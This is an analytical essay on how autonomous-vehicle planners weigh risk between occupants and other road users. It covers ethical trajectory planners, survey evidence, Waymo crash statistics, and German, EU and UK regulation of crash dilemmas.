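Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many candidate paths. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, and the planner estimates each path's chance of a collision with each of them. It multiplies that chance by the harm the collision would do, as in Goodall's score, but for each path it keeps a separate figure for each person. The car follows the lowest-scoring path for one time step, and then the planner starts again.

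Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist while a lorry drives alongside in the next lane. The car has 2.4 metres of spare width to divide between the cyclist's side and the lorry's side. Hitting the cyclist would harm only the cyclist, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brushing the lorry would harm only the car's occupant, at 0.1. The table uses invented collision rates and gives risk as expected harm per million passes.

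| Gap to cyclist / gap to lorry | Collisions with cyclist per million passes | Collisions with lorry per million passes | Risk to cyclist | Risk to occupant | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m / 1.6 m | 40 | 5 | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| 1.2 m / 1.2 m | 14 | 14 | 7 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 1.6 m / 0.8 m | 5 | 40 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |

When a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, a planner designed only to avoid collisions keeps it in the middle, where it hits something 28 times in a million passes rather than 45. A planner that minimises only harm to the occupant moves the car towards the cyclist, because only the lorry can hurt the person inside. A planner that counts everyone's harm equally moves the car towards the lorry, although it will collide more often there than in the middle.

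Designers can also choose something in between by giving the occupant's risk a weight, w:

score = risk to cyclist + w · risk to occupant

The car stays near the lorry if w is below about 1.7, drives in the middle if w is between 1.7 and 14.4, and drives close to the cyclist if w is above 14.4. Moving the car only 40 centimetres, from the lorry's side to the middle, nearly triples the cyclist's risk and cuts the occupant's by about two-thirds.

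The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. Suppose this reduces the total risk to 0.5 but takes ten seconds. If the risks to both people are weighted equally, the car should wait if the designer counts each second of delay as less than 0.6 units of harm, and pass if the designer counts it as more. The weight given to time therefore matters to the cyclist as well as to the person in a hurry.

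### Weights in learned driving

End-to-end driving systems have no separate planner with a score that engineers can read. They use a neural network to turn sensor data into a path, or directly into steering and braking. The network learns from recordings of human driving, by trial and error, or both. Nobody sets a value for w, but the network still learns how much room to leave when passing the cyclist.

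If the drivers in the recordings usually left cyclists 1.2 metres of space, the network will tend to do the same, and will copy whatever priority those drivers gave themselves. If the network learns by trial and error, engineers choose the rewards and penalties, as Roff explains. After training, however, the trade-off is spread across many parameters, and no single parameter represents the weight given to the occupant.

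Testers could still estimate the weight from the car's behaviour by simulating the same pass thousands of times and measuring the gaps. A car that kept to the middle in the example would be driving as if w were between 1.7 and 14.4. But a network need not apply the same weight everywhere, so the same car might behave as if w were 1 near a school and 20 on a wide road.

### Planners with explicit ethical principles

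Geisslinger and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, wanted people to be able to inspect how risk is distributed. They cited the 2016 finding that passengers want cars that protect them, and argued that it gives manufacturers an incentive to write planners that favour passengers over other road users. Their alternative, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 with open-source code, combines five principles, which the table applies one at a time to the cyclist and the lorry.

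| Principle | How the planner uses it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | adds the average of everyone's risk to the score | the car moves towards the lorry |
| Equality | adds the differences between people's risks | the car moves towards the lorry |
| Priority for the worst-off | adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | no preference among the three gaps, but favours passing slowly |
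| Responsibility | subtracts part of the risk of anyone who helped create the danger | if the cyclist's risk counts half in the overall risk, the car returns to the middle |
| Maximum acceptable risk | rules out any path above a fixed limit if a better one exists | with a limit of 3 per person, the car waits |

The first four principles enter the risk score as a weighted sum:

J = w_B (J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

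J_B is the average risk, J_R the reduction for responsibility, J_E the inequality between people and J_M the greatest possible harm. When a path within the risk limit exists, the planner adds terms for lost time and discomfort. Otherwise, it uses only risk.

Priority for the worst-off is a stricter version of Rawls's idea than the one in Sui's survey, because it depends on how bad the worst collision would be, not how likely it is. The car could hit the cyclist from any of the three gaps, so this principle favours none of them.

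To estimate harm, the planner uses the two road users' speeds and masses, the angle of the collision and which part of the vehicle is hit. The lighter road user changes speed more. If a 1.5-tonne car collides with a 15-tonne lorry, the car's speed changes ten times as much as the lorry's. The researchers used American crash data to convert the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, with separate estimates for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

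Responsibility is the most debatable of the five. The planner calculates where each road user could legally go, and treats someone as responsible if a collision would happen outside that area. It also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle according to its mass, much as Berkey would. But a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing an attacker, and the software can't distinguish the two. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this and never let the planner discount a person's risk completely.

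Researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Both the ethical and selfish planners made everyone safer than the standard one did. In the 100 riskiest moments for each group, people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk under the ethical planner than under the selfish one. The car's own risk was slightly higher, but it rose by less than the others' risk fell.

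The simulated accidents supported this less clearly. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car, which the researchers attributed to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other simulated road users followed fixed courses and did not react to the car, so the researchers had to leave out the responsibility principle. The study shows that changing the score can shift estimated risk away from vulnerable people, but not how many injuries that would prevent on a real street.

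Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights for the test and did not recommend specific values. They want a social consensus to determine the weights, but they also describe user choice as an important requirement. These aims conflict, because owners who could choose the weights would again have a personal ethics setting and a reason to set it in their own favour.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the same idea to software that learns by trial and error. Its "ethical" mode penalises both the average risk to all road users and large differences in risk between them, while its "selfish" mode penalises only the risk to the car. The designers can state these penalties openly during training, but the finished network does not show them.

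*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that earlier planners, including ethical ones, estimate risk only from the car's point of view. A cyclist who expects the car to stay in its lane may be in more danger when it pulls in than the car predicts. The paper's planner can therefore minimise risk as estimated from each road user's point of view. The researchers found that these estimates generally differ from the car's, and that their car drove more conservatively when its plans would be hard for others to predict.

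### Accepting a small risk for other people

A planner that gives cyclists more room could still put off potential passengers. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied what people want when the occupant faces a risk rather than certain death. Of a representative sample of 4,104 people in Germany, 1,807 answered two questions about the task correctly and took part.

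Each participant saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and moved it left or right in 99 small steps. The instructions described an accident as very unlikely but fatal to everyone involved. The closer the car was to either road user, the more likely it was to hit that one. The middle gave the lowest chance of any collision, so it was also the safest place for the person in the self-driving car.

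Krügel and Uhl varied how many people were in the neighbouring cars. When one car held more people, participants moved the self-driving car away from it and towards the one with fewer. They did so whether they imagined riding in the self-driving car or saw it empty from outside, with no significant difference between the two groups. Participants who imagined being passengers thus raised their own risk to make a crash with more deaths less likely.

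The shift was modest. In the regression, going from equal numbers to five against one moved the car about eight steps further from the fuller car among participants who imagined themselves as passengers, and about nine among observers. Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it. Krügel and Uhl suggest the extra room could be justified because cyclists pose little danger to others. The cyclist's fragility can't explain it, because every collision was fatal to everyone involved.

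People might have left the middle because they didn't realise it was safest. To check, the researchers asked 51 participants to find the safest position for themselves, and their average choice was almost exactly in the middle. Another 57 compared two pictures, and 50 of them chose correctly.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma may weaken when death is possible but not certain. They compare it to rescuing a child from a burning building, which people may be much more willing to do if they think they might survive.

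Arithmetic alone does not explain the difference. Trading a one in a million risk to yourself for a one in a million risk to each of five strangers has the same ratio as trading your life for five lives, so someone who valued every life in fixed proportion would answer both questions the same way. People may see a tiny risk as an ordinary part of travelling, or they may find it easy to be generous when they give up almost nothing. The survey does not separate these explanations, because it had no comparison group facing certain death.

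It also does not test the purchase half of the dilemma. Participants decided where the car *should* drive, which is closer to the moral questions in the 2016 surveys than to the purchase questions. A German participant who moved the car towards its emptier neighbour might still buy a model that stayed in the middle. To find out, researchers would have to offer both cars for sale and state the difference in risk.

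The results also exclude more than half of the original sample, and the people who passed the checks may be better at reasoning about risk than the public. This matters because observers who solved a well-known reasoning puzzle gave more weight to the number of passengers.

Krügel and Uhl think manufacturers already make such choices and cite a 2014 patent by the engineers Dmitri Dolgov and Chris Urmson on controlling a vehicle's position within its lane. They suggest that the judgements of a representative sample could serve as training data instead.

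### Injuries in driverless services

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes the most detailed record of how such vehicles perform. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of the number that human-driven vehicles would have had over the same distance in the same places.

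| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo itself | about 13 | about 288 | 95% | 92% to 98% |

The intervals can be calculated from the counts by treating the benchmark as exact. This assumption changes them little, because the benchmark is based on billions of miles and most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes.

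The last row, on airbag deployments, is the nearest available measure of danger to occupants. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anybody was hurt, inside or outside the car. American regulators require companies to report the worst injury in each crash but not how many people had injuries of each severity, so nobody can calculate a full injury rate for Waymo's passengers from those reports. Airbags also open when the car is empty, so the last row measures violent impacts rather than injured people.

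The benchmark comes from police records for ordinary streets, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Because people don't report every injury crash to the police, Waymo assumes that 32% are missing and raises the human figure to match. Without this correction, the benchmark for pedestrians would fall from 93 to about 63, but the reduction would only fall from 93% to 89%.

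Waymo produced these figures itself, using a method from its peer-reviewed research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the paper found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Waymo's vehicles have now driven almost five times that distance, and the percentages have barely changed.

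The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles in four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. These rates include only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, which the researchers judged to be 22% of the 736 automated-vehicle crashes they reviewed.

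ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The analysis was independent but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

Insurance claims provide another check because they come from people who say they suffered a loss. Waymo reports that the insurer Swiss Re, working with the company, compared claims over 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent vehicle models.

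The crash dilemma is about deaths, but these are too rare for a useful comparison, and Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate rate for fatal crashes. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

### Looking for a priority in the crash counts

In its published figures, Waymo does not identify any crash in which a car traded its occupant's safety against someone else's, and it has no category for such crashes. The figures record what happened, but working out whose safety a car put first would also require knowing which other paths it could have taken and how its planner scored them.

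The Waymo's own airbags opened in only about 13 of the roughly 80 Waymo crashes in which any vehicle's did, or one in six. For human-driven vehicles, the proportion is about two-thirds. The types of crash could explain this difference without the software favouring the car's occupants. Of the 80 crashes, 34 were front-to-rear collisions, which seldom open the airbags of the car in front. Waymo's cars also had no single-vehicle crashes that opened an airbag, where human drivers would have had 54.

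A car that sacrificed its occupant by swerving into a barrier would normally be recorded as a single-vehicle crash, so the absence of such crashes is evidence that Waymo's cars have not done this at any dangerous speed. It is harder to rule out that a car has hit a pedestrian to protect its passenger, because that crash would be one of the seven in the table and would look the same as a failure to stop in time.

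Better crash avoidance can also hide a policy of putting occupants first. Suppose two fleets each meet 100 dangerous conflicts with pedestrians. The first avoids 95 and protects its occupants in the other five, so it injures five pedestrians. The second avoids 80 and divides the remaining 20 injuries equally, so it injures ten pedestrians and ten occupants. The first fleet is safer for both groups, so pedestrians should prefer it, but they would be safer still if it avoided as many crashes and gave their safety more weight in the rest.

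The mix of crash types is slightly more informative than the totals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, across all the companies that report to the federal regulator. This method can't measure crash rates, but it doesn't need mileage data, which most companies don't share. If one type of crash falls faster than the total, it makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

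In Waymo's figures, crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 13% of injury crashes, compared with 20% in the human benchmark. If the cars were safer for their passengers because they shifted risk onto these other road users, we would expect that share to be higher than the benchmark. But it could be lower just because cameras and radar detect cyclists whom a tired driver would miss.

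Waymo leaves crashes in which nothing touched its own vehicle out of the comparison, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. The comparison would therefore miss the deaths in Berkey's example of the SUV that crosses the other lane, provided nothing touched the SUV.

### Riders who choose a service

In the 2016 surveys, a hypothetical buyer compared two cars. By July 2026, according to Waymo, anyone in more than ten cities could order one of its driverless cars through an app. The rider chooses a destination and accepts a price, but Waymo decides how much room the car leaves a cyclist.

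This removes the simplest way to free-ride. If a single company supplied every car in the town of a million people, the cars could all follow the same crash policy, and no rider could choose a more selfish one. This would resemble a mandatory ethics setting adopted without a public vote.

Competition could bring the dilemma back if a rival offered self-protective cars. A customer who switched would cut her risk by 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 50 million per ride if she took 500 trips a year. Most people would probably ignore that difference if the original company's car was cheaper or came sooner, though a widely reported crash might change their minds, as Bonnefon and colleagues expected. Renting by the trip does not remove the preference for self-protective cars. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik found that preference for riding as well, among people shown only the passenger's position.

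A taxi company also has a different interest from a private owner, because injuring either passengers or pedestrians is bad for its business. Its cars spend all day among the same city's pedestrians, many of whom are its customers at other times. A private owner pays for a car that protects her and rarely meets the people it endangers.

Robotaxis also drive empty for part of the day, on the way to a passenger or a charging depot. An empty car can hit a barrier to avoid pedestrians without injuring an occupant. Planning software that always treats the car as occupied might endanger a cyclist to avoid a crash that would damage only the car.

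The person who chooses the service may not be the person in the car. In Nashville and Phoenix, teenagers aged 13 to 17 can hail a Waymo through an account linked to a parent's. The parent can look up the company's crash record, but not how much weight its software gives to a passenger's safety. Comparing that record with a rival's is also hard, because other companies do not have to disclose their driverless mileage.

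## What manufacturers and laws require, and whether a mandate would cost lives

Carmakers rarely say how much weight their software gives to a passenger's safety. The best-known exception came on 7 October 2016, when *Car and Driver* published an interview with Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz. The Drive called him the first significant figure at a carmaker to take a position on the trolley problem, though it thought he had done so by accident. Within two weeks, Mercedes had disowned his remark.

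### What Mercedes said and took back

*Car and Driver* reported that all of Mercedes's future self-driving cars would give priority to the people they carried, but von Hugo's quoted words covered only the case where all you know for sure is that you can prevent one death: "Save the one in the car." *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) gives his reasoning, which is that crashes are chaotic, so if the car is sacrificed for people outside it, there is no way to know what will happen to them afterwards.

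This argument from uncertainty does not justify always putting the occupant first. Suppose staying on course saves the occupant for certain and kills five pedestrians, while swerving kills the occupant and gives each pedestrian a 50% chance of surviving. Swerving saves 2.5 people on average, while staying on course saves one. Staying on course minimises expected deaths only if each pedestrian's chance of surviving the swerve is below 20%.

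Mercedes said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed a statement in which Daimler, the parent company, denied having decided in favour of occupants. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that German law did not allow choosing one person over another. It promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable.

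The remark and the denial were both about future vehicles, not software in a working car. German regulators did not approve a Mercedes that could drive itself, with a human ready to take over, until December 2021. A car may also favour its occupants even if its maker truthfully denies having decided that it should, for example because its planning software copies human drivers.

Other companies have said less. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, cites a 2021 study of the industry in which only Nuro came close to describing what its vehicles would do in a dilemma. Nuro said its vehicles would put humans before their contents, but it makes delivery vehicles that carry no passengers, so it did not have to weigh passengers' lives against those of other people. Waymo's published safety figures cover how often and how badly its robotaxis crash, but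 include no rule for choosing between a passenger and a pedestrian.

Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their crash policies. One expert whom Milford and colleagues interviewed saw the school bus case partly as a public relations problem and concluded that neither outcome was good for the company. Jalopnik thought Mercedes was especially badly placed, because a promise to protect occupants would suggest wealthy owners running down people who couldn't afford the car.

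### The German Ethics Commission

A commission appointed by the German transport minister first met a week before von Hugo's interview appeared. A former constitutional court judge chaired it, and its 14 members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and a Catholic bishop. It published 20 rules the following June (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017).

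One rule requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. Even this rule has awkward cases, such as when the property is a road tanker full of oil or part of a city's power supply. The Commission adopted it anyway because engineers could implement it and it would usually give the right result.

Another rule covers crashes that harm people whatever the car does. It has four parts:

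- The car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile, and the Commission's explanation shows that its members disagreed. They first argued that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". They compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

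That condition is stricter than an ex ante Pareto improvement because it requires everyone to gain equally. A utilitarian mandate meets it in the imaginary town where everyone rides and walks equally often. If some people ride more than others, the mandate no longer meets the condition, even if nobody's risk rises.

The Commission then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It left open an exception when several lives are already in danger, and recommended further study. This exception might not cover the case of the ten pedestrians, because the occupant is in no danger until the car swerves.

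The Commission was more definite about occupants, holding that the state may not require drivers or users to give up their lives for others. But its protection of uninvolved people can still result in an occupant's death. If a car's brakes fail as it heads for a wall, for example, it must hit the wall rather than mount the pavement and kill someone there.

The Commission also explained why programmers can't copy what courts accept from human drivers. In German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not culpable in the circumstances. A programmer who plans the same manoeuvre years earlier does not face those circumstances.

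### What the laws adopted and left open

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, requires an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Kirchmair points out that the legislature left out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another. The Act also does not require cars to save the larger number of people.

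A decree of June 2022 added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule", a response to the remark that Mercedes had disowned. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not give those people's protection lower priority than its occupants'. A European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles set a similar rule in August 2022.

| Question | Ethics Commission, 2017 | German Act and decree, 2021 and 2022 | EU regulation, 2022 |
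|---|---|---|---|
| May the car weigh lives by age or other personal characteristics? | no | no | no |
| May it put its occupants before people outside? | it must not sacrifice uninvolved people | no | no |
| Must it save the larger number? | no offsetting, but reducing injuries in general may be justifiable | not settled | not settled |
| Must it sacrifice its occupant? | no such duty | not stated | not stated |

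These rules appear to forbid cars that put their occupants first, but not to require cars that minimise deaths. A car could comply by giving everyone's life equal weight and minimising deaths, or by choosing at random. A car that always braked in its lane might also comply, since it would not be choosing its occupants over anyone.

The EU regulation also requires emergency manoeuvres to "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users. Kirchmair says this might or might not include steering towards a smaller group to save a larger one, depending on the interpretation. The German duty to reduce harm is similarly vague. Kirchmair wants lawmakers to put numbers in the rules, because manufacturers can otherwise satisfy them in many different ways. For planners like those Geisslinger and colleagues describe, a law could set an upper limit on the weight a car gives to its occupant's risk.

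In 2020, before the EU regulation, an expert group appointed by the European Commission declined to give a solution for every dilemma. According to Kirchmair, the group thought a car might have difficulty switching from its normal way of minimising risk to a special dilemma mode, and wanted the public to help decide what should happen. Unlike the regulation, the group's report has no legal force.

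The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself does not specify how a vehicle should divide unavoidable harm between its occupants and other people. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so in 2026 it was still preparing much of the detail.

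Most of the driverless taxis discussed so far operate in the United States, where Kirchmair found in 2023 that neither federal nor state law dealt with crash dilemmas. Arizona, for example, requires a vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, but that rule is about ending a trip safely.

No jurisdiction appears to require a vehicle to sacrifice its occupant to save a larger number of people. The German and European duties to reduce harm come closest if they are read broadly, but German courts might reject that reading. Jutta Stender-Vorwachs and Hans Steege, legal scholars whom Kirchmair quotes, argue that a law putting pedestrians' lives ahead of an occupant's would violate the constitutional guarantee of human dignity.

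Kirchmair thinks a utilitarian rule could be lawful elsewhere in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and he argues that a state is responsible for deaths whichever rule it chooses. If it forbids cars from sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one, more people die, and if it requires them to do so, the state has decided that the smaller group will die. If the state sets no rule, companies make the decision. He concludes that the Convention probably neither requires nor prohibits utilitarian programming, though only a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights could settle this.

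### How many lives a delay could cost

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a utilitarian mandate could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of AVs. Whether it would depends partly on how much safer AVs would be than human drivers. They cited a forecast that AVs would eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents.

Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, slightly fewer than the United States had in 2021. If AVs prevented 90% of these deaths, which is a stronger assumption than preventing 90% of accidents, full adoption would save 36,000 lives a year and leave 4,000 deaths. A utilitarian mandate that prevented 1% of the remaining deaths would save another 40 lives a year.

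A mandate that delays full adoption by one year costs 36,000 lives, which is as many as it saves in 900 years. If it prevents 10% of the remaining deaths, it saves 400 lives a year and needs 90 years to make up for the delay. In general, the number of years needed is

T = L · a / [(1 − a) · m]

where L is the delay in years, a is the share of road deaths that AVs prevent, and m is the share of the remaining deaths that the mandate prevents.

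| Share of road deaths that AVs prevent | Years to make up for a one-year delay if the mandate prevents 1% of the rest | Years if it prevents 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 |

The safer AVs are, the more deaths a delay in adoption causes and the fewer remain for the mandate to prevent. With the 90% figure, a 30-year mandate would save lives overall only if it delayed adoption by less than 12 days, or by less than four months if it prevented 10% of the remaining deaths.

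A rule about crash dilemmas may not prevent even 1% of the 4,000 remaining deaths. In a dilemma with one occupant and five pedestrians, a utilitarian car kills one person and a self-protective car kills five, a net saving of four lives. For the rule to save 40 lives a year, there would have to be ten such crashes a year, accounting for 50 of the 4,000 deaths. Himmelreich doubts whether such crashes happen at all, so the real number could be much lower.

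A rule about ordinary driving might do better. If requiring cars to slow down at crosswalks and leave cyclists more room halved the remaining deaths, it would save 2,000 lives a year. At that rate, it would take 18 years to make up for the lives lost to a one-year delay. Such a rule would also be less likely to cause a delay, since each rider would only have to accept a slightly slower trip and, at most, a tiny increase in risk.

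### Whether a mandate would delay adoption

The calculation estimates how many people would die because of a delay, but not whether a mandate would cause one. The evidence for a delay is the drop in purchase ratings from 59 to 21 in the 2016 surveys, which can't be converted into a number of lost sales or months of delay.

What people say they would choose can differ widely from what they do. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane's *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021) reports that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, whereas over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Part of that difference may come from who chooses to be tested. It is still a reason for caution in predicting behaviour from surveys, but it does not show whether AV buyers would be more or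 less reluctant than they say.

Under a mandate, every AV on sale would follow the same rule, so anyone who refused it would have to drive, take a bus or stay at home. If AVs are much safer than human drivers, someone who keeps driving to avoid being sacrificed is probably choosing the more dangerous option. Some people would do that, just as some drive because they are afraid of flying, but many would not give up the convenience of an AV because of a very rare kind of crash.

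The rule also can't put buyers off unless they know about it. The Mercedes rule is in an annex to a technical decree, which few people will read before ordering a car. But one sentence in a motoring magazine led Mercedes to issue a public denial. A crash in which a car killed its passenger by design could quickly change demand, even if the rule had gone unnoticed for years.

Regulation could also speed up adoption. Milford and colleagues cite evidence that crash ethics is among the public's concerns about AVs, and Kirchmair thinks the lack of rules could reduce trust as these cars become more common. Regulation helps airlines in a similar way, because passengers who know nothing about aircraft maintenance can rely on someone else having checked it. In the imaginary country, a rule that brought full adoption forward by one month would save 3,000 lives, as many as the 1% mandate saves directly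 in 75 years.

This is as speculative as the claim about delay, and the two effects might come from different kinds of rule. A ban on putting occupants first could reassure pedestrians without alarming many buyers. People would probably be less willing to accept a law requiring a car to kill its owner to save a larger number of people. Germany's experience can't settle the matter, because its law does not require the sacrifice that participants in the 2016 surveys were asked to imagine.

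A government that wanted a utilitarian rule could reduce the risk of delaying adoption by introducing the rule only after most people had switched to AVs. This would also spare the earliest riders the extra risk of riding in utilitarian cars while they were still rare. Some buyers would expect the rule and hesitate, but far fewer lives would depend on their decision.

Savulescu and colleagues go further, writing that if people are less likely to buy the more ethical car, governments can offer incentives or even coerce them. A subsidy would be fairly uncontroversial, but compulsion would meet resistance from the German Ethics Commission. It accepted that AVs might be ethically required if they prevented enough harm, yet held that greater safety alone could not justify forcing people to use them.

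### How far public opinion should decide

Any such rule needs some public support, but people can be prejudiced or confused, and majorities can mistreat minorities. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine's results useless for deciding whom cars should spare. Savulescu and colleagues replied that philosophers disagree too, and that relying only on their intuitions would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

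Their alternative, collective reflective equilibrium, adapts a method associated with Rawls in which one person adjusts their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The collective version starts with survey data, from which researchers discard answers that depend on wording, mood or an unrepresentative sample. Policymakers and experts then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories, ideally after citizens' juries have discussed the issue. The more of these theories support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy. A preference that no reasonable theory supports is dropped, however popular it is.

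The authors apply this to the Moral Machine, whose participants preferred on average to spare women over men and larger groups over smaller ones. They reject the preference for women because it conflicts with utilitarian, contractualist and Kantian theories. They keep the preference for larger groups because utilitarians and contractualists support it, although a strict Kantian might not. They also cite a study of a medical dilemma in which 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin to decide between saving five people and saving one.

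The agreement between utilitarians and contractualists is weaker evidence than it looks. The contractualist in the example asks what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian, and assumes they would want the best chance of survival. This is close to Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, which leads to maximising the average result, so the two theories are hardly independent. A contractualist who followed Leben's maximin rule, or who compared complaints one at a time as Scanlon does, might not give the same weight to the number of lives saved.

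The first step is also harder than they suggest. They consider the Moral Machine's data fairly robust, partly because people gave the same answers to written descriptions as to pictures. But both formats made people choose a side, which Bigman and Gray's experiment suggests may have exaggerated their preferences. In any case, the results give little guidance about occupants, because the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers ranked eighth of nine in strength, far behind the preference for sparing the larger number.

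It is also hard to decide which public preference should count, because the 2016 participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but did not want to buy them or have the law require them. Savulescu and colleagues treat the reluctance to buy as free-riding, which the law should overcome. The opposition to enforcement is harder to dismiss. Policymakers have some reason to discount it if people were protecting their own interests, but less if they objected to the state deciding who should die, a moral view that many philosophers and German lawyers share. A citizens' jury could ask people for their reasons, which the 2016 surveys did not.
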